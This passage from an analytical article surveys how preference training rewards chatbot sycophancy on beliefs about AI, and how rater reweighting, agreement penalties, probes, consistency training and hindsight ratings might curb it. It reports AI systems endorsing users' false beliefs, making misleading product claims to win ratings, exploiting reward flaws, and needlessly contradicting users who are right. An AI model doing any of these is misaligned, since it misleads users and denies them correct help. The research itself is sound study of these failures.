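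The weights change nothing on the "woken up" prompts, because validation-seeking users are 60% of the people who send them, regardless of how often they rate. To make the ratings on these prompts resemble those of the whole user base, the developer would have to weight everyone else's ratings about 28 times as heavily. That would require knowing which users are validation-seeking, and it would go beyond correcting for rating habits.

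The method can't recover the views of people who never rate. It also works less well for users who click mostly when an answer pleases them. The weights can partly account for this because the log includes unrated answers, but the correction still depends on the assumption that silent users would have rated like similar users who clicked. No published study seems to have measured how this weighting affects sycophancy.

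### Trusting the reliable raters

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often observers make mistakes when the correct answers are unknown. The method first estimates the correct answers from the majority and scores each observer against those estimates. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to observers with high scores, and repeats the process until the results settle.

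Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this to preference training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate each annotator's chance of choosing answer A, answer B or a tie for each possible true preference. They then give more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. At one setting, a unanimous vote counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators.

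They tested the method on two public datasets. On the one with more annotators, where 227 people rated 10,461 pairs, it raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Some other gains were larger, but the benchmarks measured general quality, not sycophancy. The method also treated 29% of the comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under simple voting, so much of the human feedback on a divisive subject could be lost. The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to annotators who had rated very little, which made their scores unstable. Most chatbot users would also rate too little to get stable scores.

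The worked example shows a more basic weakness, which is that the method treats the majority's preference as correct and then strengthens it. The figures assume that every comparison sets an agreeing answer against a correction, and that the developer scores raters only on this subject. On the "woken up" prompts, the majority favours agreement, so the method scores validation-seeking users as 95% reliable and everyone else as 40% reliable. Weighting by those scores raises the share favouring agreement from 73% to 83%. In the other case, the share starts at 51% and rises to 61%. If it had started just below half, the same procedure would have lowered it to about 41%.

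Giving each rater a single score across all subjects doesn't solve this. Ben, the believer who rewards only agreement, may be an excellent judge of recipes and spreadsheet formulas. He would earn a high score from those and keep his full influence on questions about consciousness.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a weight to each comparison instead of each rater, so it doesn't need several people to judge the same pair. It models the probability of the choice that a rater reported as

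$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right)m$$

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the choice fits the preferences the model has learned. A weight w of 1 takes the choice at face value, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method can separate good ratings from bad ones only if most are good, because it puts its low weights on the minority that doesn't fit. On the "woken up" prompts, that minority is the people who preferred the correction.

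### The median rater

Other methods are meant for raters who lie about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single rater can, in the worst case, make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. However, with k raters, any such method can deliver only 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction in some cases. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

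The team's compromise is approximately strategyproof under some extra assumptions. It estimates a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer, and uses cautious estimates where there is little data. One extreme rater can't move the median far, and a rater who submits many ratings still counts only once.

Using the median works well while validation-seeking users are a minority. In the example, the median stays at 0.41 points against agreement until they pass half of all raters. At 60%, it jumps to 2.94 points in favour, and the chatbot learns as if raters preferred agreement 95% of the time. In any case, the rule has no basis for flagging Ben, since he reports his taste honestly.

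It also needs far more ratings per person than a chatbot usually gets. One term in the error bound grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings each one gives. Doubling the number of raters therefore requires four times as many ratings from each to keep that term constant.

### Noticing that people disagree

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, needs only ordinary comparisons. In one version, the reward model gives each answer an average score μ and a spread σ, and it predicts that

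$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an answer that divides raters.

The team tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, without telling the model which came from raters judging helpfulness and which from raters judging harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had picked up the hidden disagreement. The team then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With this scoring, a second version of the model preferred the harmful answer for 13% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot), compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

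A developer could score sycophantic answers in the same cautious way. On the "woken up" prompts, 40% of raters put agreement 0.41 points below a correction. A score based on any part of the distribution below the 40th percentile would rank agreement lower, even though most raters strongly prefer it. This is the best result any of these methods achieves on those prompts, but it assumes that raters are divided over the agreeing answer rather than the correction. Comparing only the two answers shows how much raters disagree about the difference between them, but not which answer causes the disagreement. If the model attributes it to the correction, cautious scoring will favour agreement. Comparisons with other kinds of answer could show which one divides raters. Even then, a rule that avoids divisive answers will sometimes avoid a correction that a user needs to hear.

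Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues try to represent the people who disagree by learning a set of reward functions. Their procedure starts with a pool of candidate functions, goes through the recorded preferences in random order, and discards the candidates that get each one wrong until a single candidate is left. Repeating this with new orders yields functions that satisfy different groups, without anyone having to label the groups. One of them might reflect Ben's taste, which would be useful to know, but the procedure doesn't determine whether the chatbot should follow it.

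Shirali and colleagues show that a second comparison from the same user is enough to correct part of DPO's error in estimating people's average reward. But in the worked example, a more accurate estimate would help the validation-seeking users, because their preference is stronger.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for keeping majority preferences from overriding minority ones. The method groups raters by which of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its group, and repeats both steps. It then trains the chatbot to improve results for whichever group is currently least satisfied.

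The team tested MaxMin with simulated raters played by GPT-4. As one group grew to outnumber the other ten to one, an ordinary reward model's accuracy at predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%. For that group, a chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model beat the starting model only 45% of the time, while one trained with MaxMin did so 60% of the time. The larger group also did slightly better with MaxMin. The method sorted raters into the two groups perfectly after four rounds, but the groups in that test were the same size, so it may not find a 5% minority.

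Reweighting to protect a neglected minority of raters is attractive if they are low-income students who want to hear about grants. But the method could equally protect the preferences of people who want to hear that their chatbot loves them, and being only 5% of raters would no longer limit their influence.

The outcome in the worked example depends on where the developer sets zero on each group's reward scale, which is an arbitrary choice because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If a correction is worth zero to everyone, any agreement leaves the ordinary users worst off, and the chatbot should never agree. If agreement is worth zero to everyone, any correction leaves the validation-seeking users worst off, and the chatbot should always agree. Setting zero halfway between gives a chatbot that agrees half the time. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak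 assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks answers the same way wherever the scales start, which rules out MaxMin.

### Answers that both sides like

Bridging rewards an answer for pleasing people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original name, describes the method, which predicts user u's rating of note n as

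$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and i_u measures how generous the user is. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The remaining term, i_n, measures the note's appeal beyond its viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if i_n was at least 0.40. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the current system has additional filters, including one that requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note that leans strongly to one side fails even if it is popular.

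Bridging suits a question like "are you conscious?". Suppose 90% of believers and 10% of sceptics approve of "yes", while 60% of each group approve of "nobody knows". If four out of five raters are believers, "yes" wins a simple count by 74% to 60%. Bridging in effect gives the two groups equal weight, which lowers approval of "yes" to 50%, so "nobody knows" wins.

Bridging does less well in the worked example. If validation-seeking users and everyone else sit equally far on either side of the midpoint, the agreeing answer gets the average of 95% and 40%, or about 68%, whatever the mix of raters. This is because bridging gives the small group as much weight as the large one, and the large group doesn't mind agreement very much. Bridging helps only if the two groups hold opposite beliefs and each dislikes hearing the other's beliefs confirmed.

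Bridging also needs several people to rate the same answer. If one believer approves of an answer, it may be good (a high i_n) or may merely suit believers (a high f_n), and only ratings from people with other views can show which. Thousands of people may see the same note on X, but a chatbot writes most of its answers for one person, and nobody else rates them.

A developer could show the answers to other people, though users may not want strangers reading about their relationship with a chatbot. The developer could instead predict how those people would rate the answers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this for AI-written notes, using a reward model that predicts how different types of users would rate each note. For the prompt "my AI has woken up", such a model would have to predict sceptics' reactions from very few examples, since sceptics rarely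 send that prompt.

Finding the camps is also hard, and *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) calls it the fundamental challenge of bridging. Community Notes infers people's viewpoints from their votes alone, and the 2022 version used a single scale. In a chatbot's data, a single scale like that might capture politics or a taste for long answers, and believers and sceptics about AI could end up on the same side. Bridging therefore seems most practical for a few common questions about AI, with a panel of raters whose beliefs the developer has asked about.

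### Who decides which beliefs are respectable

Several of these methods would work better if the developer simply counted believers' ratings for less. The obvious objection is that a company would then be deciding which beliefs about AI are respectable, on a matter in which it has an interest. If chatbots might be conscious, the company might owe them something, and it might face awkward questions about shutting them down. Discounting people who think that AI will end the world, or that it is all hype, would reduce the influence of the company's critics. (The interest doesn't always run the same way, since a user who thinks a chatbot loves them may be a loyal customer.)

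Consciousness is the hardest case because developers have already trained models to take a position on it. Ishikawa and colleagues trace the practice to rules that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, under which a chatbot should not claim to have preferences, feelings or opinions.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured how common such denials are in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, then had it respond to that prompt and answer a survey about what its thinking had been like. An AI judge labelled models as denying that they had preferences or experience in 11% of conversations when choosing a prompt and 18% when answering the survey.

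Denial rates varied widely between companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the first step to 85% in the survey. DeTure takes this clustering as a sign that denial is company policy, and argues that companies have "strong institutional incentives to train denial regardless of ground truth".

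That is a reasonable reading of the most extreme cases, but DeTure inferred the training from what the models wrote and didn't examine how they were trained. The results also fit poorly with the paper's claim that the major labs have quietly agreed on denial, because 84 of the 115 models issued denials in at most a quarter of conversations at either step. Those models wouldn't necessarily say they were conscious, since the first question was about enjoyment and the survey's introduction encouraged models to describe their inner workings. DeTure also acknowledges that the labels can fail to distinguish an admission of uncertainty from a flat denial, and that nobody knows the right answer.

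Even so, what a chatbot says about its inner life seems to depend heavily on who made it. Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings and self-awareness, and trained copies to do the reverse. The models trained to express feelings were less sycophantic when asked questions designed to elicit sycophancy, but did worse on a test of truthfulness. Because the study compared two altered versions, it can't show which had moved away from the original. It does suggest that a chatbot's claims about its feelings are separate from its tendency to give in to users, so a company can't justify training denial simply as a way to reduce sycophancy.

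### What a rating entitles a user to

Whether it is wrong to discount a rating depends on what the rating was for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their choice binds the designers because of who the raters are.

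If raters are only there to apply the company's judgement, the company can overrule them whenever it likes. OpenAI's early work on following instructions was close to this. OpenAI said openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it screened out annotators who agreed with them too rarely. If ratings are evidence about a fact, the company should give the most weight to the raters who know most. But if raters are there to show what the public thinks, or to decide on its behalf, removing dissenters defeats the purpose.

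Users' thumbs ratings have a weak claim to authority. Coyne argues that a group of raters has authority only if it is random or representative and the company has agreed to be bound by it. Users who click thumbs are self-selected, and no company has agreed to be bound by their ratings. Discounting Ben's thumbs-up therefore doesn't take away a vote he was entitled to. By the same reasoning, weighting each rating by the inverse of the user's chance of rating is easy to defend, because it makes the raters more representative without considering what anyone believes.

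Coyne also thinks that companies have something like a property right in how their products talk, which supports letting them choose a chatbot's tone. But on political controversies he recommends letting a representative group decide, even where there is a fact of the matter. Chatbot consciousness probably belongs with these controversies, since reasonable people disagree and nobody can check. A company may still decide the matter itself, but it shouldn't then say that its users taught the chatbot what to say. Coyne compares that to "agency laundering", in which an organisation appears to hand over responsibility for a decision it still makes itself.

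### Judging the rating instead of the belief

A good reply to the objection is that a developer can discount how a person rates without judging what they believe, by applying the stance-reversal test to raters. The developer shows a user two pairs of answers about AI consciousness. The better-argued answer agrees with the user in the first pair and disagrees in the second. Let q be how much the user values the better argument and c, as before, the credit for confirmation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that the user picks the better argument are q + c in the first pair and q − c in the second, so half the difference is c.

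Suppose Ben picks the better argument 90% of the time when it agrees with him and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The log-odds are 2.2 and 0, which makes c about 1.1. A sceptic who favoured the opposite side just as strongly would get the same c and the same discount. Anna shares Ben's belief but picks the better argument equally often whether or not it agrees with her, so she would keep her full weight.

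No published method seems to do this. The closest is in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which proposes weighting annotators by how consistent they are when they see the same question again later, reworded, or with the answers reordered. Ben could pass all of those checks because he prefers agreement every time.

The reply answers the charge that discounting raters punishes a belief, at least in principle, but it is hard to apply because someone has to decide which argument is better. If the company writes feeble arguments for machine consciousness and labels them strong, thoughtful believers will look biased, or sceptics will look unusually fair. It would help if people with opposite beliefs wrote and graded the arguments together.

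A positive c isn't always a fault either. Someone with good reasons for a belief can reasonably suspect that a clever argument against it contains a mistake. A programmer who has seen a chatbot invent references should be hard to persuade that it never does. The discount is therefore safest on questions like consciousness, where nobody has grounds for much confidence, and least suitable for claims that a developer could check.

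The developer would also have to run the test deliberately rather than rely on ordinary logs. If a chatbot usually denies having feelings, sceptics seldom see an answer that contradicts them, so the logs would show the believers' bias but not the sceptics'. Testing individuals also takes many ratings. With 20 comparisons of each kind, the estimate of how often someone picks the better argument could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Guessing each user's c from the beliefs they express instead would discount people for their beliefs after all, and Anna would lose her influence along with Ben.

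If a company trains its chatbot to deny being conscious, and then discounts ratings from biased believers and biased sceptics equally, the chatbot will still deny it. The test can make the treatment of raters fair, but it can't justify the chatbot's original answer. To justify that answer, the company would need to publish its rule and its reasons, or follow Coyne's advice and let a representative group decide what the chatbot should say.

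## Correcting the reward or collecting different feedback

When most people who write "my AI has woken up" want agreement, reweighting their ratings rarely helps. A developer can instead count every rating equally and then adjust the reward, or collect ratings in a way that favors agreement less.

### The smallest penalty that works

An agreement penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that keeps a chatbot from endorsing such a belief more often after training than before.

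It follows from their amplification formula, in which training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the average exponential reward of agreeing answers divided by that of corrections. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer shrinks m₁ by a factor of e^(−βλ) and leaves m₀ unchanged:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{e^{-\beta\lambda}\, m_1}{m_0}$$

The odds stay the same if the last fraction equals 1. Solving for λ gives

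$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where the zero covers cases in which training would not raise agreement anyway.

Suppose the agreeing answer wins 73% of comparisons, and rewards don't vary within either group of answers. Then m₁/m₀ is e^(0.99β), the pressure β cancels, and the penalty is 0.99, the same as the reward gap. At pressure 3, a chatbot that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 89% of the time afterward without the penalty, but still 30% with it.

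When rewards vary, the right penalty can differ from the average gap. In the earlier example where a few corrections earn very high rewards, agreeing answers earn 0.85 more on average, but the penalty needs to be only 0.33 at pressure 1 and can be zero at pressure 2.

The correction lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still favours clearer and kinder answers, both among those that agree and among those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting chatbot is the closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced, among all chatbots that agree no more than the starting model.

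Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts that express false beliefs. This controls only the average rate of agreement across those prompts. Suppose half of them have a reward gap of 0.99, the other half have a gap of −0.29, and the chatbot initially agrees 30% of the time on both halves. At pressure 1, a penalty of 0.43 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 43% on the first half and falls to 17% on the second.

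The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy that the model had before preference training. In five of the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues, preference training didn't raise sycophancy, so the smallest penalty needed to prevent an increase would be roughly zero.

A larger penalty can reduce agreement further. Reducing agreement from 30% to 5% at pressure 1 for the chatbot in the 73% example requires a penalty of about 3.1, which could outweigh much of the rest of the reward. Yang and colleagues would intervene earlier, in the training data. In all three of their models, the four datasets that most strongly activated an internal marker of sycophancy came from fine-tuning, not preference training.

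### Detecting agreement

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty, but an earlier experiment used a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on about 400 labelled examples to estimate how sycophantic an answer was from the reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

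They then had a chatbot comment on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one. With the ordinary reward, best-of-N made the comments depend more on the user's opinion as N rose to 32, whereas with the penalty they depended on it less. They didn't check whether the comments became worse in other ways, and choosing among 32 answers is fairly mild optimization pressure.

Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on matters of opinion learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. To correct this, they added examples where the user was right and agreeing counted as acceptable.

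*One Bias After Another* suggests that this problem is hard to remove. The study looked for a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to a bias, then removed it. This worked well for length biases, but it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. A probe with better examples might be more effective, but the two kinds of agreement seem closely entangled inside these models.

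Detectors also miss some agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues point out that a chatbot can endorse a belief through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality. If a detector misses 20% of agreeing answers because they are subtle, and a developer applies the penalty of 0.99 at pressure 3, agreement still rises from 30% to 67%. About five in six of the agreeing answers are now subtle, because training has taught the chatbot to agree in ways the detector misses.

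### When nobody knows which belief is false

The penalty is meant to apply only to false beliefs, so someone has to identify them. That is feasible for common misconceptions, but not for questions like whether a chatbot is conscious or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Penalising all agreement would be a poor substitute. Suppose a chatbot agrees 80% of the time with users who are right, and raters are indifferent between answers that agree and answers that disagree. A penalty of 0.99 would lower this rate to 60% at pressure 1 and 17% at pressure 3.

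A more promising approach is to stop the reward from depending on what the user believes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set out a version of this based on counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a reward should stay the same if only an irrelevant feature changes. They add a second term to the usual training objective for a reward model, which, for a yes-or-no feature such as agreement, amounts to

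$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \gamma\, \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid \text{agrees}),\, P(r \mid \text{doesn't agree})\big)$$

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, and γ sets the weight given to that difference. If agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards than others, the second term pushes the two reward distributions together. In a variant, the researchers apply this term separately to preferred and rejected answers. That seems better suited to agreement because agreeing answers can still earn more overall if they are more often the better ones.

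The test of the method used a dataset in which the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected answer did so the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of test prompts. The basic method reduced this share to 63%, and the variant reduced it to 20%.

Those are large improvements, but the test is weak evidence about sycophancy because the users in its prompts suggested the correct answer. The chatbot learned to stop using a stock phrase with people who were right. The method also compares distributions across the whole dataset, so a reward model could favour agreement about relationships and corrections about trivia, and the two biases might cancel out.

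*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that doesn't require naming the unwanted feature in advance. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. Training adjusts the split until a second predictor can't predict people's preferences from the other part. The first part should then hold everything that drives preferences, leaving irrelevant features in the second. The team reports that this made rewards less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

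Validation-seeking users, though, choose an answer partly because it agrees with them, so agreement is a cause of their preference and not just a feature that accompanies good answers. A method that keeps whatever causes people's preferences should keep their preference for agreement too, unless a developer decides that this cause shouldn't count.

Beliefs about AI allow a more direct approach, because a developer can change a user's stated belief by editing one sentence. The developer could score the same answer as a reply to a user who believes the AI is conscious and as a reply to one who doubts it, then use the average. Suppose "yes, I'm conscious" scores 1.2 with the believer and 0.2 with the sceptic, and "no, I'm not" scores the reverse. Both average 0.7, so averaging removes the reward for agreeing with the user. It would still favour either definite answer over "nobody knows" if that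 reply scored 0.6 with both users.

Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* found that their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer began with an admission of doubt. Removing a direction from the models' internal activity worked well against this bias, though not against the bias towards agreement. The corrected models still preferred a direct answer when they could identify the right one, and preferred a hedged answer when they couldn't. Their accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The questions used to test for this bias had known answers, but the same correction might help "nobody knows" score better as an answer to questions about consciousness.

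Developers can also train the chatbot itself to ignore the user's belief. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contained an irrelevant cue. They used two methods, neither of which requires anyone to know the correct answer. One trained the model on its own outputs and the other on its internal activity, and both reduced sycophancy equally well.

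*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency methods that reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) made sycophancy worse. The paper's explanation is that agreeing with the user is already a consistent strategy, so training for consistency can reinforce it. It probably matters a great deal whether the model learns to repeat an answer written before or after the user gives an opinion, because only the later answer could be an attempt to match that opinion.

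### Asking someone else

A developer could also collect different ratings, most simply by having a stranger rate the answer. This should reduce the bias if the author-coupling conjecture is right. In the worked example, a random sample of raters prefers the correction, so no penalty would be needed.

A rater who doesn't know the user can still reward an answer for supporting the user's belief, but not if that belief is hidden. If a user writes "I know you have feelings, so what are they like?", the rater could see only "Do you have feelings, and if so, what are they like?" Raters may still favour answers that match their own beliefs, so it would help to use a panel with a mixture of beliefs.

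Answers often reveal the user's belief, as in "You're right that I have feelings," so someone would have to edit them as well. Editing also removes information that the rater may need. A frightened user who thinks his chatbot is about to die needs a different answer from someone asking idly about consciousness, but a rater who sees only the edited question might prefer a reply that is accurate but rather cold.

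Splitting the rating task would avoid some of this. The user could rate whether an answer was clear, kind and useful, while strangers who can't see the user's belief rate whether its claims are reasonable. But the user's rating would still include some reward for agreement, since people find it hard to judge an answer's qualities separately. There seems to be no published test of hiding users' beliefs from raters, whether or not the user also rates the answer.

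### Asking again later

In their study of Claude users, Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and one experiment shows why that could matter.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the user had to ask about them. With ordinary feedback, the user rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, when a false claim that a television has 8K resolution would still please a user who needs it. With "hindsight simulation", the rating comes after a language model has simulated what the user buys and whether it meets the requirement. Language models also played the users and gave the ratings during training.

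The reasoning behind the method is that an assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but can't raise a later rating that way if the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. Even if the simulated outcome is wrong, the assistant gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations.

The team then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it.

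| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the version trained on immediate ratings and the hindsight version almost equally, so a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation wouldn't have shown which one was misleading them. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 0.685, the immediate-ratings version 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. These differences are small, so the large gain in honesty about products may not carry over to how the model responds to users' opinions.

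Delayed ratings work best when the user finds out what happened. A shopper soon discovers that a television lacks 8K, but a user has no comparable way to discover that his chatbot isn't conscious. A forecast of AI catastrophe might take decades to check. Simulating the outcome doesn't help either, because the result would depend on the simulator's own answer to the disputed question.

Some consequences of these beliefs are easier to observe. Someone who calls AI useless can find out whether a tool saves time at work, and someone who believes that a chatbot loves him may later regret having stopped seeing his friends. A later rating could record that regret without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot was conscious. But later ratings would leave out people who never return, and they might reward a comforting answer that did no visible harm.

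### Principles and AI judges

A developer could replace raters with an AI judge that follows written principles. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this kind of feedback, since written rules needn't inherit annotators' biases. Papadatos and Freedman tested a reward model trained only on AI-made preferences. Using it to pick the best of many answers made comments on poems less sycophantic, even without the penalty. But reinforcement learning against the same reward model made a chatbot slightly more sycophantic. The researchers also suggest that the reward model may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

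Other results are less encouraging. The AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured sycophantic answers more than people did, and written principles against sycophancy didn't stop one reward model from rewarding it. AI feedback can also bring new biases. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular chatbots. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some. The study suggests that reward models may learn this bias from AI-written training data. A developer who replaced users with AI judges might therefore remove some flattery but add a preference for text that sounds like a particular model.

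Questions about AI consciousness are especially awkward for an AI judge. A judge trained to deny having feelings may score such denials highly, and every chatbot trained on its judgements could inherit that position. Telling the judge to be accurate won't solve this. It would be better to show it two matching conversations, one with a believer and one with a sceptic, and ask whether the chatbot treated both fairly.

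Bhalla and Gligorić tested a similar idea on chatbots. They had models work out how they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, and then give a final answer. This reduced sycophancy more effectively and consistently than telling models not to let the user's assumption influence them. It is still unclear whether this also works for judges.

### Needless disagreement

All of these methods can produce a chatbot that argues with people who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured this in 1,000 cases where a model gave a wrong answer and the user then supplied valid information. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted the information only 27% to 47% of the time. The paper's method, SMART, uses reinforcement learning to improve how models reason about a user's claim.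 Models trained with SMART accepted valid information 65% to 80% of the time and still resisted false suggestions well.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an earlier finding that suppressing sycophancy inside a model also suppresses agreement with correct users. It reports that this suppression can also weaken the model's ability to correct itself when challenged. The size of this effect seems to depend on how much the model may write before answering, so a tester who allows only one-word replies could misjudge how a correction affects ordinary conversations.

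Attempts to fix other biases have also gone too far. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers selected training data to counter this. *One Bias After Another* found that several newer models now prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

But the trade-off varies between reward models. In that study, one model sided with users 99.6% of the time when they were right and 58% when they were wrong. Another did so 96% and 24% of the time. If users are right less than about 90% of the time, the second model makes fewer mistakes overall. A developer should report both rates, because a chatbot that always disagrees would look perfect if judged only on how often it sides with users who are wrong.

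On disputed questions, a developer can't calculate either rate, but can still use a stance-reversal test to detect a chatbot that moves away from whatever the user believes.

### Comparing the methods

The costs below use Lambert's estimates for human and AI preferences.

| Method | Cost | What it may lose | Risk of needless disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | A few hundred labelled examples, plus a check on each answer | Warmth, if the detector mistakes it for agreement | High, unless limited to beliefs known to be false |
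| Ignoring the user's stance | A second version of each prompt | What a user's opinion reveals, such as expertise | Moderate, since correct users lose influence too |
| Strangers who can't see the user's belief | $1 to $10 or more per comparison, plus editing | Personal fit, and whether the advice worked | Low |
| Ratings after the consequences | A long wait, or a simulation | Users who never return | Low |
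| AI judges | Less than a cent per comparison | Anything only the user knows | Depends on the judge and its principles |

The risks in the last column are partly guesses, because nobody has compared these methods in a single experiment.

For common misconceptions, a modest agreement penalty seems reasonable, provided that the developer also checks how the chatbot treats users who are right. For disputed beliefs about AI, ignoring the user's stance and asking strangers who can't see it look like better choices, because neither requires anyone to declare a belief false. Human raters are also affordable if a developer uses them only for these questions. If 3% to 9% of prompts touch on the nature of AI, as in the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited, a million comparisons would include 30,000 to 90,000 of them, which would cost roughly $30,000 to $900,000 to rate, before editing.
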